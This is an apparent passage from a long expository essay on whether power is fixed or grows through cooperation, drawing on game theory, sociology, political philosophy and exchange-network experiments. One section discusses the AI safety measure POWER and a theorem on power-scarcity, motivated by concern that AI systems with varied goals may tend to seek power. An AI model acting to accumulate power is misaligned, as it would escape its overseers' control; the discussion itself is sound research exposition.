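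Grossi and Turrini illustrate the swap with a story about two horsemen. A passer-by offers $100 to the owner of whichever horse is slower in a race to a nearby tree. Both riders hold back until neither horse is moving. A second passer-by then suggests that they exchange horses. Each man now rides his rival's horse and wants it to win, so both gallop and the race finishes.

This theorem gives a reason to expect cooperation where agents depend on each other. In *Dependence in games and dependence games* (2011), Grossi and Turrini build this mutual dependence into the definition of what a group can do. In a "dependence game", a coalition can force an outcome only if reciprocal dependence supports it. In coalition logic, Dora and Emil can together produce any of the four outcomes in the table, including the one in which Emil helps and gets nothing. In the dependence game, they can produce only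 two, the one where both help and the one where both refuse. Both prefer the first, so they should agree on it. More generally, Grossi and Turrini proved that the agreements no coalition can improve on are those whose outcomes lie in the game's "core", the set of outcomes that no coalition is both able and willing to leave.

The result makes joint power look less different from the exchanges of Ana and Ben. Dora and Emil only exchange favours, yet this lets them guarantee a payoff that neither could guarantee before. But the horsemen actually hand over their horses, whereas Dora and Emil, like Ana and Ben, can each gain by cheating.

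In another of Grossi and Turrini's examples, three jurors face the same temptation. All want a guilty verdict, but each would rather leave the others to vote for it. A juror acting alone can guarantee a payoff of 1. Two who agree to vote guilty can guarantee 2 each, and all three together can guarantee 3 each, so their joint power grows with every juror who joins. But if two vote guilty and the third does not, the third gets 4, which is more than the 3 each gets when all cooperate.

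### Effort lost in groups

Someone who leaves the work to others when pulling a rope is harder to spot than a juror who votes the wrong way. The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups, and found that the average effort per person fell as the group grew. Later psychologists knew his results mainly from a 1927 report by Walther Moede, and for decades nobody seemed to know where the original was, until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described it in detail. The figures people usually quote are best read as a rough guide because, according to the business website Sortlist, they come from second-hand reports rather than Ringelmann's own text. The last column below multiplies the effort per person by the number of people.

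| People pulling | Effort per person | Total, in units of one person pulling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 85% | 2.55 |
| 8 | 49% | 3.92 |

Eight people pulling together exert about as much force as four would if no effort were lost. This does not refute the claim about joint power, because a group can achieve less than the sum of its members' efforts and still far more than any of them alone. Suppose each person can pull with a force of 1 unit alone, and a cart stuck in mud needs at least 3 units to move. One person cannot move it. Three people could just move it if their strengths added up fully, but they fail because some effort is lost. Eight people succeed. If the cart needs 5 units, even eight people fail, although their separate strengths add up to 8. Lost effort therefore raises the number of people needed for a joint power, and rules out some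 joint powers that addition would predict.

Ingham and colleagues (1974) repeated the rope-pulling experiment. They used the psychologist Ivan Steiner's distinction between what a group achieves and what it could achieve with its members' abilities. They explained that rope pulling suits this comparison because the group's potential is just the sum of the individual pulls. A group might fall short of that sum because people pull at slightly different moments or angles, or because they don't try as hard.

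To separate the effects of poor coordination and reduced effort, the experimenters had some participants pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling with them. Poor coordination could not weaken their pull because nobody else was pulling. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a summary of the research, these participants pulled significantly less hard than those who thought they were alone. At least part of the loss therefore came from reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing. This counts against Marx's belief that mere contact with others makes each worker more efficient, at least for this task.

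Coordination can cause losses even when everyone tries hard. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport* (2018) describes ants that carry loads together. Bigger groups moved no faster than small ones, possibly because all the carriers have to settle on the same speed. But ants were less likely to leave the bigger groups. This matters because few new ants join once a load is moving, so a group that loses its carriers too quickly never gets the load home. Measuring only speed would miss this benefit of the extra ants.

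Software teams are harder to judge. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2021) cites some studies in which developers in larger teams produced more per person and others in which they produced less. It is also less clear how much a team could have produced at its best, because contributions to a program do not simply add up like pulls on a rope.

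People sometimes try harder in a group than alone. *The Role of Sex in Individual and Group Rowing Performance* (2026) contrasts Ringelmann's result with the Köhler effect, in which people may increase their effort when the group's success depends on them and they feel indispensable. The effect is reportedly strongest among weaker members. The Köhler effect suggests that people should loaf less when a group has only just enough members for its task. For example, if three neighbours try to lift a tree that takes three people to lift, each can see that the other two could not lift it without help.

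A group of that size is also fragile, because each member needs all the others (AND-dependence). If each neighbour has an independent 90% chance of coming, all three will come about 73% of the time. Inviting a fourth neighbour raises the chance of having at least three to about 95%, but when all four come, each can lift a little less without the lift failing.

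## The case that power is only redistributed

People who think power only changes hands start from cases where someone has to lose, such as two runners racing for one apple or two parties fighting for one office, rather than cases where nobody does, such as three neighbours lifting a tree off a road. They believe the cases with a loser are typical, or that they show what power really is.

The view goes back at least to ancient Java. According to research by Benedict Anderson, cited in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012), people there assumed that the universe contains a constant quantity of power, so one person could gain power only if there was less of it elsewhere. The Mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought the same of both power and wealth, and concluded that a nation gets rich by making its trading partners poor. In the 1970s, the political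 scientist Robert Gilpin argued that two states can both grow richer, but that "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss".

### Power as an excess over others

In *Elements of Law*, Hobbes defined power as an excess over others because he thought one man's power hinders the effects of another's, so equal powers cancel out. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, calls this the "positionality claim" and illustrates it with two people racing to grab an apple. The faster one gets it, and the slower one's speed achieves nothing. If both train until they are twice as fast, the same person still gets the apple.

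The same reasoning applies to armies. Suppose three countries have 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Their differences from the average are +10,000, 0 and −10,000. If each recruits another 10,000, these differences stay the same, and all three have more soldiers to pay. Differences from the average always add up to zero, so no amount of recruiting can raise their sum.

Hobbes's argument is most convincing when people want to be ahead of others for its own sake. He defined glory as the pleasure of thinking oneself more powerful than a rival, and two rivals cannot both be right about that. The argument also fits war, in which each side wants to impose its will on the other. The realist school of international relations extends it to peacetime by treating a state's power as its chance of winning a future war.

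But powers cancel out only if people use them against each other. Hobbes lists friendship among a person's powers, and Field points out that two friends' powers combine. If one apple-picker stands on another's shoulders, they can reach fruit neither could reach alone. Field concludes that friendship cannot truly be a power by the standards of Hobbes's early work. Excluding friendship makes the theory consistent, but the theory then leaves out much of what helps people reach their goals.

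Hobbes did not stick to the definition of power as an excess either. Field notes that *Elements of Law* describes evenly matched people as having equal power, though by that definition they would have none. In *Leviathan*, eleven years later, friends and reputation count as powers in their own right because they bring a person help. Read adds that the general definition in *Leviathan* doesn't mention rivals. The conflict comes from the circumstances Hobbes then describes, in which goods are scarce, no law protects anyone and the safest plan is to attack first. It is a separate question whether one person's power must still come at another's expense once there are courts and police.

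A Harvard dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), similarly concludes that everyone's power can rise at the same time if power means the ability to carry out one's intentions. It adds that scarcity, conflict and people's desires may make this difficult in practice.

*Leviathan* also describes another kind of relative power, which is harder to dismiss. Hobbes writes that a person's worth is a price that depends on how much others need that person. A good military commander is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peacetime. By the same logic, a skill brings less power over others as more people acquire it. If every villager learns to read, the village scribe loses customers and power-over, but power-to rises across the village because far more people can read a letter.

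### Mills, Parsons and the comparison with money

In *The Power Elite*, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) defined the powerful as those who can "realize their will, even if others resist it". He argued that the few people at the top of the big corporations, the federal government and the armed forces made the decisions that mattered in the United States. Their power came from their positions, and without those positions, Mills wrote, the hundred most powerful men in America would be powerless.

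The scarcity of positions of command is a strong argument for the redistribution view. Mills observed that Americans knew the United States had dropped the atomic bomb on Japan in their name, although nobody had consulted them. If a handful of people have the final word on such a decision, everyone else lacks it, and building more bombs doesn't change that.

Talcott Parsons, another American sociologist, replied in 1957 that Mills had looked at how people divide power but not at how they produce it. Parsons called Mills's concept of power "zero-sum", and according to Read, he apparently introduced that term to the study of power. He compared Mills to somebody who studies the distribution of wealth without asking where wealth comes from. For Parsons, power is a society's capacity to mobilise its resources for goals to which it has publicly committed itself.

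In a 1963 paper, Parsons compared power to money and the creation of power to bank lending. Suppose savers deposit $100 and the bank lends $80 of it to a baker. The savers can still spend their $100 by cheque and the baker has $80 to spend, so together they can spend $180. This works only while people trust the bank. If all the savers want cash at once, the bank has only $20 to give them.

Parsons thought governments create power in a similar way. Citizens promise to obey laws and support policies because they expect the government to use the resulting power for goals they share. The government can then do things nobody could do before. His main example was the New Deal, the American government's expansion of its role in the economy in the 1930s. Both systems need some coercion, since banks rely on courts to make borrowers repay and governments punish people who break the law.

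Trust in government can also collapse, as trust in a bank does during a run, and total power then shrinks instead of moving from one group to another. Parsons thought this had happened in the 1950s under McCarthyism, when accusations of disloyalty undermined the trust on which legitimate power depends. He also allowed for constant-sum periods. If a government carries out only its routine business, one group can gain power only at another's expense, much as in an economy with no net new investment.

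Parsons's label "zero-sum" fits Mills's definition of power better than it fits Mills's account of history. Mills wrote that the means of power available to decision makers had "increased enormously", which would be impossible if the total were fixed. He objected to who controlled them. Read points out that Parsons could be right that societies create power even if Mills was right that a small group was taking more and more of it.

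In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called Parsons's treatment of power "at least as partisan" as the view it was meant to replace. He thought Parsons had ignored most of the points in dispute or dismissed them as unimportant. Giddens wanted to know how a society comes to share its values and how it maintains that agreement. If a government's power depends on citizens' trust, it matters whether they trust it because it serves them well or because it controls their schools and newspapers.

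The political theorist Steven Lukes took this point further in 1974, arguing that the supreme exercise of power is to make other people want what you want them to want, so that no conflict appears. He defined power as affecting others in a way that is contrary to their interests. On this definition, people who believe they gained from an exchange may still have been subject to the other party's power. Ana's brochure in Latin could be an example, if Ben talked her into wanting it.

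Lukes later abandoned this definition. In 2005 he allowed that power can affect people's interests for better or worse, and used "domination" for the harmful kind. Read suggests a reason: people who want to overthrow an oppressor need power over the oppressor and, to some extent, over one another. If power always harms those subject to it, overthrowing an oppressor can only replace one dominator with another.

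By 1984 Giddens had also come to defend a more positive view of power, as a means of getting things done that both enables and constrains people. Read finds this too general, because even a slave owner's power "enables" slaves to do certain tasks. An answer to the redistribution view has to explain why some uses of power leave people much more able to act than others do.

Read's main objection to Parsons is that he explains how the power of a whole society can grow but not what happens to the people in it. Read compares him to an economist who can track national income but knows nothing about the median household. Suppose ten families can each reach three goals, 30 in total. They put one family in charge of irrigation, and it soon controls the water. That family can now reach 25 goals and the other nine can reach two each. The total has risen to 43, but nine of the ten families have lost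 power. Read notes that the sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states in much this way.

Read allows that a gain in power can be genuine even if someone loses. Otherwise, no reform that took power away from a dictator could count as a genuine gain. But he admits that it is hard to say how many people have to share in a gain before it counts as collective, and he thinks nobody has yet worked out a satisfactory theory of power as something that can grow.

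One of the two most promising replies he finds is Mark Haugaard's account of democratic elections. Suppose two parties compete for ten terms of office. If the winner of the first election bans its rival, it governs for all ten terms. If both respect the rules, they might govern for five each. The total is ten either way, so office itself is constant-sum. But a party in opposition can still organise, publish and stand again, which a banned party cannot do. Haugaard argues that total power is therefore greater under democratic rules. Read adds that this depends on the losers having a real chance of winning later, so it would not help a minority that loses every election.

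### Steiner and the conservation of liberty

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that a society's total liberty never changes. He reasons from observations such as the fact that two people cannot stand on the same spot at the same time. Losing an election is different, because the losers may still be able to organise.

He starts from the idea that people are free to do something if nobody else would prevent them. Every action needs physical components. A picnic, for example, needs a patch of ground for an hour or two. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) summarises the next step as saying that people who are free to act have "actual or subjunctive possession" of those components, meaning that they already control them or would if they tried to act. While one person controls a thing, others do not. Since there are only so many things, places and moments, one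 person's liberty can grow only if somebody else's shrinks.

The argument is a useful correction to accounts that count only one side's gains or losses. A farmer who fences off a field gains control of it, and the people who used to walk there lose that same control. If the council takes down the fence, control returns to the walkers. On Steiner's view, both sides are arguing about how liberty is distributed, though either can claim to be defending it.

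The abolition of slavery is a hard test for the claim that liberty is conserved. Zwolinski, in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, observes that abolition freed some 12 per cent of the population of the United States, and that if anything could make a country freer, surely this could. But slave owners lost their control over other people's labour and movements. If liberty is conserved, their loss exactly equals the former slaves' gain, and the country as a whole became no freer. Someone who accepts this can still condemn slavery as a grossly unjust distribution of liberty, but many people will see the conclusion as a reason to doubt this way of measuring liberty.

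Steiner knew that liberty is hard to measure. He begins *How Free* (2010) with the puzzle that history books and news reports constantly call one person freer than another, although it is far from clear how anyone would work this out.

Even if he is right about liberty, the same need not be true of power-to. A woman who cannot swim is free to cross a lake if nobody would stop her, but she doesn't have the power to do it. Swimming lessons would give her that power without taking control of anything from anyone else.

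A deeper reply questions whether control of things is the right measure of liberty. Ian Carter, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, measures freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. These can change even when the total control people have over things does not. Suppose Lena controls a bicycle frame and Sam controls a pair of wheels, and neither will let the other use their part, so neither can ride. Then they agree that Lena will have the whole bicycle in the morning and Sam in the afternoon, so each can ride for part of the day.

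| | Lena controls | Sam controls | Rides possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the agreement** | the frame, morning and afternoon | the wheels, morning and afternoon | 0 |
| **After the agreement** | the frame and wheels, morning only | the frame and wheels, afternoon only | 2 |

If we count control of one part for half a day as one unit, Lena and Sam each have two units before the agreement and two after it. The total is therefore unchanged, yet each of them can now go for a ride.

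Both owners can become more able to do what they want even though control over the bicycle parts is conserved. Steiner could rightly answer that each has given something up, as Lena can no longer hang the frame on her wall in the afternoon. If every possible use of a part counted equally, the losses might balance the gains. But Lena wants to cycle and has no wish to decorate her wall, so losing that use does not offset her gain.

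### Voting power

The total is easier to study in a committee, because researchers can list every way its members could vote. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of each member's power. They imagined members joining a bill's supporters one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes first give the bill enough support to pass. A member's power is the proportion of possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

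Suppose a company has three shareholders. Olga has 50 votes, Piet has 49 and Rosa has 1, and a proposal needs 51. The three can add their votes in six orders, and the shareholder whose votes complete the majority is pivotal. Olga is pivotal in the four orders where she comes second or third. When she comes first, the next person is pivotal, which is Piet in one order and Rosa in the other. Olga's share of power is therefore 4/6, and Piet and Rosa have 1/6 each, even though Piet has 49 votes and Rosa has one.

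Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the shares always add up to one. On this measure, a shareholder can gain power only if another loses some. The measure makes sense if shareholders are fighting over a fixed sum, such as last year's profits, but is less helpful if they want to know whether the company can make decisions at all.

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure for this second purpose, the "power of a collectivity to act". It is the proportion of all possible groups of voters that could pass a proposal. Three shareholders can form eight groups, including the empty group. If a proposal needs 51 votes, the groups that can pass it are Olga and Piet, Olga and Rosa, and all three together, so the company's power to act is 3/8.

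The table shows what happens if the company requires more votes. It also gives each shareholder's chance of deciding the result if the other two vote by coin toss. Each row lists the figures for Olga, Piet and Rosa in that order.

| Votes required | Shapley–Shubik shares | Chance of deciding | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 60 | 3/6, 3/6, 0 | 2/4, 2/4, 0 | 2/8 |
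| 100 | 2/6, 2/6, 2/6 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/8 |

The shares add up to one in each row, but the company's power to act falls from 3/8 to 1/8. The chances of deciding add up to 5/4 in the top row and 3/4 in the bottom one, so their total isn't fixed either.

Now suppose the company starts by requiring all 100 votes and then lowers the requirement to 51. By the Shapley–Shubik measure, Piet and Rosa each lose half their power, and Olga gains what they lose. Their chance of deciding stays the same, while Olga's triples. But Piet and Rosa each lose the ability to block any proposal alone, a loss that neither the chance of deciding nor Coleman's measure shows. Only Olga keeps that ability, and the company can act more easily partly because the other two have lost it.

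More power to act is not always useful. If the company required only 50 votes, the shares of power would still be 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, but five of the eight groups could pass a proposal. Olga could pass one alone, and so could Piet and Rosa together, so the two sides could spend the whole year reversing each other's decisions.

### POWER in constant-sum games

A voting index covers only one kind of decision. AI safety researchers wanted a more general measure, because they worry that AI systems with many different goals might all find it useful to gain power. They write the name of their measure in capitals, POWER, to distinguish it from the ordinary word. In simplified form:

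POWER = the best result an agent can expect, averaged over the goals it might have

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want tea, coffee or juice, and scores 1 for getting the right drink and 0 otherwise. If a machine sells only tea and coffee, the traveller's POWER in front of it is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. Adding juice would raise POWER to 1, even on a day when the traveller wants tea, because POWER averages over all the goals the traveller might have.

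Jacob Stavrianos, working with the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, extended this definition to several agents. What you can achieve in a team project depends on whether your teammates help you, ignore you or work against you. Stavrianos therefore holds the other agents' strategies fixed and asks how well one agent could do by responding to them as well as possible. A strategy here is a rule for how to act given each goal the agent might have. Each agent knows its own goal and the odds of the others' goals, and all agents act at the same time.

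The theorem covers games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, whatever their goals and whatever they do. It has two parts:

1. The players' POWER adds up to at least c.
2. It adds up to exactly c only if the players are in equilibrium.

A player's POWER is the reward from the best possible response, so it cannot be lower than the reward the player actually expects. Because the game is constant-sum, the players' expected rewards add up to c, so their POWER adds up to at least c. The two totals are equal only in equilibrium, when every player is already responding in the best possible way.

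In matching pennies, for example, the matcher wins if the two coins match and the opponent wins if they don't. The winner scores 1 and the loser 0, so c is 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average over goals. Suppose the opponent shows heads half the time throughout.

| Matcher shows heads | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
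| Three times in four | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the matcher always shows heads, the opponent could win every time by showing tails. The opponent isn't doing so, but POWER measures what a player could achieve. As the matcher becomes less predictable, this opportunity shrinks, and the total falls until it reaches 1. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. Only one of them can win, but each makes so many mistakes that either could win easily by playing well. Two perfect players would make no mistakes for each other to exploit.

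Stavrianos uses the term "power-scarcity" for the tendency of one player's gain in POWER to come at another's expense. The table only partly supports this, because the opponent's POWER falls from 1 to 0.5 while the matcher's stays at 0.5. The total is fixed only in equilibrium, where a player can have more POWER only if others have less. Turner had expected the total to be constant in every case and was surprised that it wasn't.

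One reader commented that the result seemed "pretty obvious", since anyone who plays a constant-sum game better leaves the others less room to get what they want. The same reader found it more interesting after going back to the proof and noticing how players' mistakes raise the total. But the original criticism matters to the question of whether power in general is scarce. The theorem assumes that rewards are scarce and derives the scarcity of POWER from that, so it cannot show that rewards are scarce in real life.

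The theorem also leaves out some ways of gaining power over others. Turner mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In the games covered by the theorem, everyone chooses at the same time, so nobody can gain an advantage by committing first.

The constant-sum assumption is reasonable for chess and for contests with a single prize. Stavrianos suspects that total power is highest at the opposite extreme, when all the players have identical rewards. Ana and Ben are in between. When each has time for two jobs, swapping work raises the number of goals they reach from two to four, so their rewards have no fixed total and the theorem does not apply. It would apply if they later competed for a prize that only one of them could win.

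## The case that cooperation creates power and also concentrates it

When one of ten families took charge of irrigation, the number of goals the families could reach rose from 30 to 43, but nine of the families could reach fewer than before. People who think cooperation both creates and concentrates power consider this pattern common. They accept that people can do more together, but expect most of the gain to go to whoever coordinates the work or is hardest to replace.

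Power can become more concentrated even if nobody loses any. Suppose the irrigation had raised the number of goals the family in charge could reach from three to 24, and the number each other family could reach from three to four. Every family could then do more than before, but the share of the total held by the family in charge would have risen from 10% to 40%. Whether the others should welcome this depends partly on what that family could now do to them, such as cutting off their water.

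### Collective and distributive power

The sociologist Michael Mann discussed how the two effects are connected in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Schroeder's *Introduction* to a book of essays about Mann explains his distinction between distributive power, which some people have over others, and collective power, an idea he took from Parsons. People gain collective power when they cooperate and so "enhance their joint power over third parties or over nature". A village gains power over a river by building a dam, but if it raises an army, it gains power over its neighbours, who lose some of theirs.

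Mann argued that collective power tends to produce distributive power. To reach a shared goal, people divide up the work, and somebody has to supervise and coordinate it. Each worker deals with one part while the coordinators direct the whole. The workers may greatly outnumber the coordinators, but they usually comply because they have no organisation of their own that would let them do otherwise.

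If ten villagers build a canal and one of them assigns the work, she can run the project by talking to the other nine. If those nine want to act without her, and each has to reach an understanding with every other, they need 36 understandings. They could avoid this by choosing a coordinator from among themselves, but that person would then have the same advantage.

The American sociologist G. William Domhoff also thinks that collective power comes first. In *Basics of Studying Power*, he points out that if a group produced nothing, its members would have nothing worth fighting over. He adds that a large group of followers is already hard to organise, and that leaders can make it harder by favouring some and punishing others.

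But people cooperated for most of human history without permanent rulers. Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who analysed hundreds of accounts of small societies. Some of the hunter-gatherers who led hunts, performed rituals and settled disputes tried to exploit their positions. One shaman said he could probably stop a dangerous snowstorm, but only if he had sex with two girls, and the husband of one of them refused. Ordinary members kept would-be rulers in check with gossip, criticism and shunning, and occasionally by killing them.

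Domhoff thinks this changed when permanent hierarchies appeared at the dawn of civilisation and ordinary members could no longer replace their leaders. If he is right, coordination concentrates power mainly when the coordinators are hard to remove. The canal diggers have much less to fear from their coordinator if they choose a new one every month.

The early societies were not equal for everyone, however. Men restrained each other's ambitions, but Domhoff notes that they often cooperated through the same hunting, fighting and religious groups to exclude or subjugate women. He calls male dominance the first power structure in human history.

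Mann's comparison of states is also evidence against any simple link between collective power and domination. He distinguishes despotic power, which rulers exercise over society, from infrastructural power, the state's ability to work through society and carry out its decisions. Schroeder's summary lists four combinations of the two.

| Type of state | Despotic power | Infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
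| Feudal states | Low | Low |
| Pre-modern empires and absolute monarchies | High | Low |
| Authoritarian states, such as Nazi Germany | High | High |
| Modern democracies | Low | High |

A modern democracy can tax, school and vaccinate millions of people, which no medieval king could do, although its leaders are far less free to act as they please. Mann also thought that industrialisation and capitalism enormously increased collective power without fundamentally changing how people shared it. So on his own evidence, institutions can resist the tendency towards distributive power.

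### Who gains from combined work

Proudhon complained that employers pay for each worker's labour but not for what the workers achieve by combining it. Marx later explained in *Capital* how this can happen without anybody breaking a contract. Each worker sells their labour separately, before they start cooperating, so the employer pays for a hundred individual workers and gets their combined power for nothing. That power seems to belong to the employer's capital because the workers never have it outside the employer's workshop.

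Suppose ten potters can each earn £50 a day alone. In a workshop where they share the tasks, they produce pots worth £800 a day, which is £300 more than they would earn separately. If plenty of other potters want the jobs, the owner may need to offer only £55 each. The potters then gain £50 between them and the owner keeps the other £250. If all ten bargained together and nobody could replace them, they might get half of the £300, which would raise their pay to £65 each.

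The owner provides a kiln, finds customers and bears the loss in a bad month, so the owner's £250 may not all belong to the potters. If they could get all this elsewhere for £150 a day, a fairer estimate of what they lose is £100. Marx's argument is strongest where workers could easily run the business themselves but cannot afford the premises, and weakest where the organiser's own skill produces most of the gain.

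The owner also gains control over what the potters make, when they start and whether they keep their jobs. *Power*, a textbook chapter on employment relations, describes a tension between the power-to that organisations need to get things done and the power-over that comes with an unequal relationship. Higher wages would not remove this tension, because a well-paid potter still has to do what the owner wants.

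### How power accumulates

Marx's explanation relies on the employer owning the workshop. Castelfranchi makes a more general argument, in which people with equal property could also become unequal in power. He holds that one agent can transfer power to another, and that agents can accumulate it as a kind of capital. Social power also adds to personal power. For example, a builder whom many people are willing to help can borrow better tools, learn from more colleagues and take on larger jobs, which gives still more people a reason to help. People may also come to want power for its own sake, and go on collecting it after they have enough for their other goals. He concludes that the spontaneous trend is necessarily towards inequality.

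Feedback alone does not guarantee that power becomes more concentrated. Suppose the translator Ben has six clients and his rival Carla has four, and every two clients bring in one more. Ben then has nine clients and Carla has six. The gap grows from two to three, but Ben's share of the clients is still 60%. His share increases only if his client base grows at a higher rate than hers. The argument therefore needs a reason why those who are ahead grow at a higher rate.

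*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* contains several possible reasons why cooperation concentrates power. One is that an agent can negotiate better terms when its partners have few alternatives. If Ana is the only programmer in a town with three translators, she can ask for better terms than any of them could, even if translation is harder. With the extra income or free time, she can learn another skill that the town lacks.

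Agents can also deliberately make others depend on them, as Ben did when he broke Ana's translation machine. The table compares such tactics with a harmless way of gaining influence, in which Ben gets better at his job.

| What Ben does | What Ana can do alone | Her other options | Ben's power over Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a better translator | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Breaks her translation machine | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
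| Persuades her that she needs a brochure in Latin | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Spreads false rumours about Carla | Unchanged | Seem worse | Rises |

Ben's power over Ana rises in every row, but someone becomes better at something only in the top row. Measuring only Ana's dependence therefore wouldn't distinguish a useful new skill from sabotage.

Falcone and Castelfranchi add that such changes can happen without Ben planning them. If someone else damages Ana's machine, or it wears out, Ben gains the same advantage. Growing dependence therefore doesn't prove that the stronger party has done anything wrong.

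Trust capital is the advantage an agent has because others believe it able and willing to do what they need. Falcone and Castelfranchi measure it by adding up these beliefs across everyone who might want the agent's help, so a brilliant translator whom nobody has heard of has none. An agent may have a good reputation without realising it. An agent who notices that clients overrate them can study until they deserve the reputation, or profit from it while the clients cannot check.

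An agent can build trust capital by showing evidence of its qualities, such as a certificate. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that certificates from more trusted issuers cost more and work better. This favours people who already have money. A prosperous translator can pay for a respected diploma and attract more clients than an equally good translator who can't afford one.

One person's trust capital can also grow while the community loses. Castelfranchi says in *Trust and relational capital* (2011) that the trust capital of individuals and that of a group can conflict. Suppose three clients each rate two translators, Ben and Carla, at 0.9 for ability and 0.9 for willingness. Multiplying the two ratings gives each translator a trust capital of 0.81 per client, or 2.43 in all. Ben then spreads a rumour that Carla lets people down, and the clients lower her willingness to 0.3. Her trust capital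 falls to 0.81. Ben's is unchanged, but his share of the total rises from a half to three quarters. The total falls by a third, and the clients will now turn down some help that Carla would gladly have given.

Reputations can diverge even when nobody spreads rumours. Buskens, Corten and Snijders (2020), in *Advances in the Sociology of Trust and Cooperation*, summarise work by Arnout van de Rijt and Vincenz Frey on "reputation cascades", which can occur in online markets. A seller who happens to get an early customer has a record to show the next one, while an equally honest seller has none. Van de Rijt and Frey found that such cascades can make sellers' earnings unequal for arbitrary reasons. In computer models, the result held when information about sellers spread less reliably and when the market ran for longer. Castelfranchi's argument depends on this kind of faster growth, though a simulation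 cannot show how much of the inequality in a real market comes from luck.

Experiments with people confirm that beliefs about a partner can affect who gains. In 2000 the sociologist Shane Thye led participants to believe that they were trading with somebody of higher, equal or lower status. Participants valued the same goods more highly when a high-status partner held them, and high-status participants earned more. High status seemed able to make up even for a weak bargaining position. Status differs from trustworthiness, but both can get people better terms even when what they offer stays the same.

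### Exchange networks in the laboratory

To find out whether position in a network alone gives people power, researchers had to separate its effects from those of talent, wealth and reputation. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews four decades of experiments that attempt this. Most of them follow a design that Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues published in 1983. The experimenters randomly assign each participant a position in a network that determines who may trade with whom. Two connected people exchange offers on how to divide a fixed number of points, and if time runs out before they agree, neither gets anything.

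Positions are assigned at random, so cleverer or tougher participants are as likely to get a weak position as a strong one. If people in one position regularly earn more, the position is probably the cause.

The rules about how many deals a person can make are crucial. Emerson called a network negatively connected if a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, and positively connected if it does not. Suppose three people are in a row, the middle person can trade with either end, and each deal gives the two traders 10 points to split. If the middle person can make only one deal per round, one end gets nothing. An end person who was left out last round may offer the middle person six points, the other end may offer seven, and the bidding may continue until the middle person gets nine. The table shows the results after ten rounds if the two ends make equal numbers of deals.

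| | Middle person | Each end person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deal per round, ends bid against each other | 90 | 5 | 100 |
| One deal per round, even split | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Two deals per round, even splits | 100 | 50 | 200 |

Without trade, all three would have nothing. In the top row, exchange produces 100 points and everyone gains, but the middle person gets 90 of them. When the middle person can make two deals per round, the people at the ends have no reason to outbid each other. The middle person still earns twice as much as either of them, but gets half of the total instead of nine tenths.

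Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment varied the value of deals while giving everyone the same number of trading relations. In the balanced networks, all relations were equally valuable. In the unbalanced ones, deals with the central person were worth more than deals among the others. The gap in earnings between the central person and the rest shrank to a very low level in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. Having many possible partners is therefore not enough to equalize earnings if none of them offers a good deal.

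In later work, Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed a rule for predicting how two people will divide their points. They expected bargaining to settle where the two are equally dependent on each other. In simplified form:

A's share − A's best alternative = B's share − B's best alternative

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 points. Ana could get six from somebody else, while Ben has no other offer. The rule gives Ana eight points and Ben two, so each gets two more than they could without the other. In an experiment published in 1993, Yamagishi and Cook found that people in strong positions earned more, as the rule predicts.

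The most central position isn't always a strong one. Suppose five people, A to E, are in a row, and each can make one deal per round with a neighbour. A can trade only with B, and E only with D, so B and D each have a partner with nowhere else to go. A, C and E compete to trade with B and D, and one of the three must go without a deal every round. C is therefore in much the same weak position as A and E, despite being in the centre.

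Since then, researchers have proposed many other rules. In 2008 David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson tested ten theories against experimental results, and Cook and Yamagishi's came ninth. The best theory also considered how likely each person was to end up without a deal, and how much that risk made them concede. The theories gave different predictions of how large the advantage would be in a given network, so the calculations above are only rough guides.

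The experiments are good evidence that some networks concentrate the gains from exchange, but much weaker evidence that cooperation tends to create such networks, because the experimenters decided who could trade with whom. The experimenters also fixed the number of points in each deal, so a participant could not use a strong position to make the whole group more productive, as a good organiser might.

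### Coalitions, newcomers and fairness

People in weak positions can stop bidding against each other. In 1984 Cook and Mary Gillmore let the two weaker people in a three-person network form a coalition against the stronger one. They did so more often when power was more unequal. The coalition and the stronger person then shared the points almost equally, but two people had to divide the coalition's share. In the three-person row, such a coalition would move the outcome from the top line of the table to the middle one, where each end person has 25 points and the middle person has 50.

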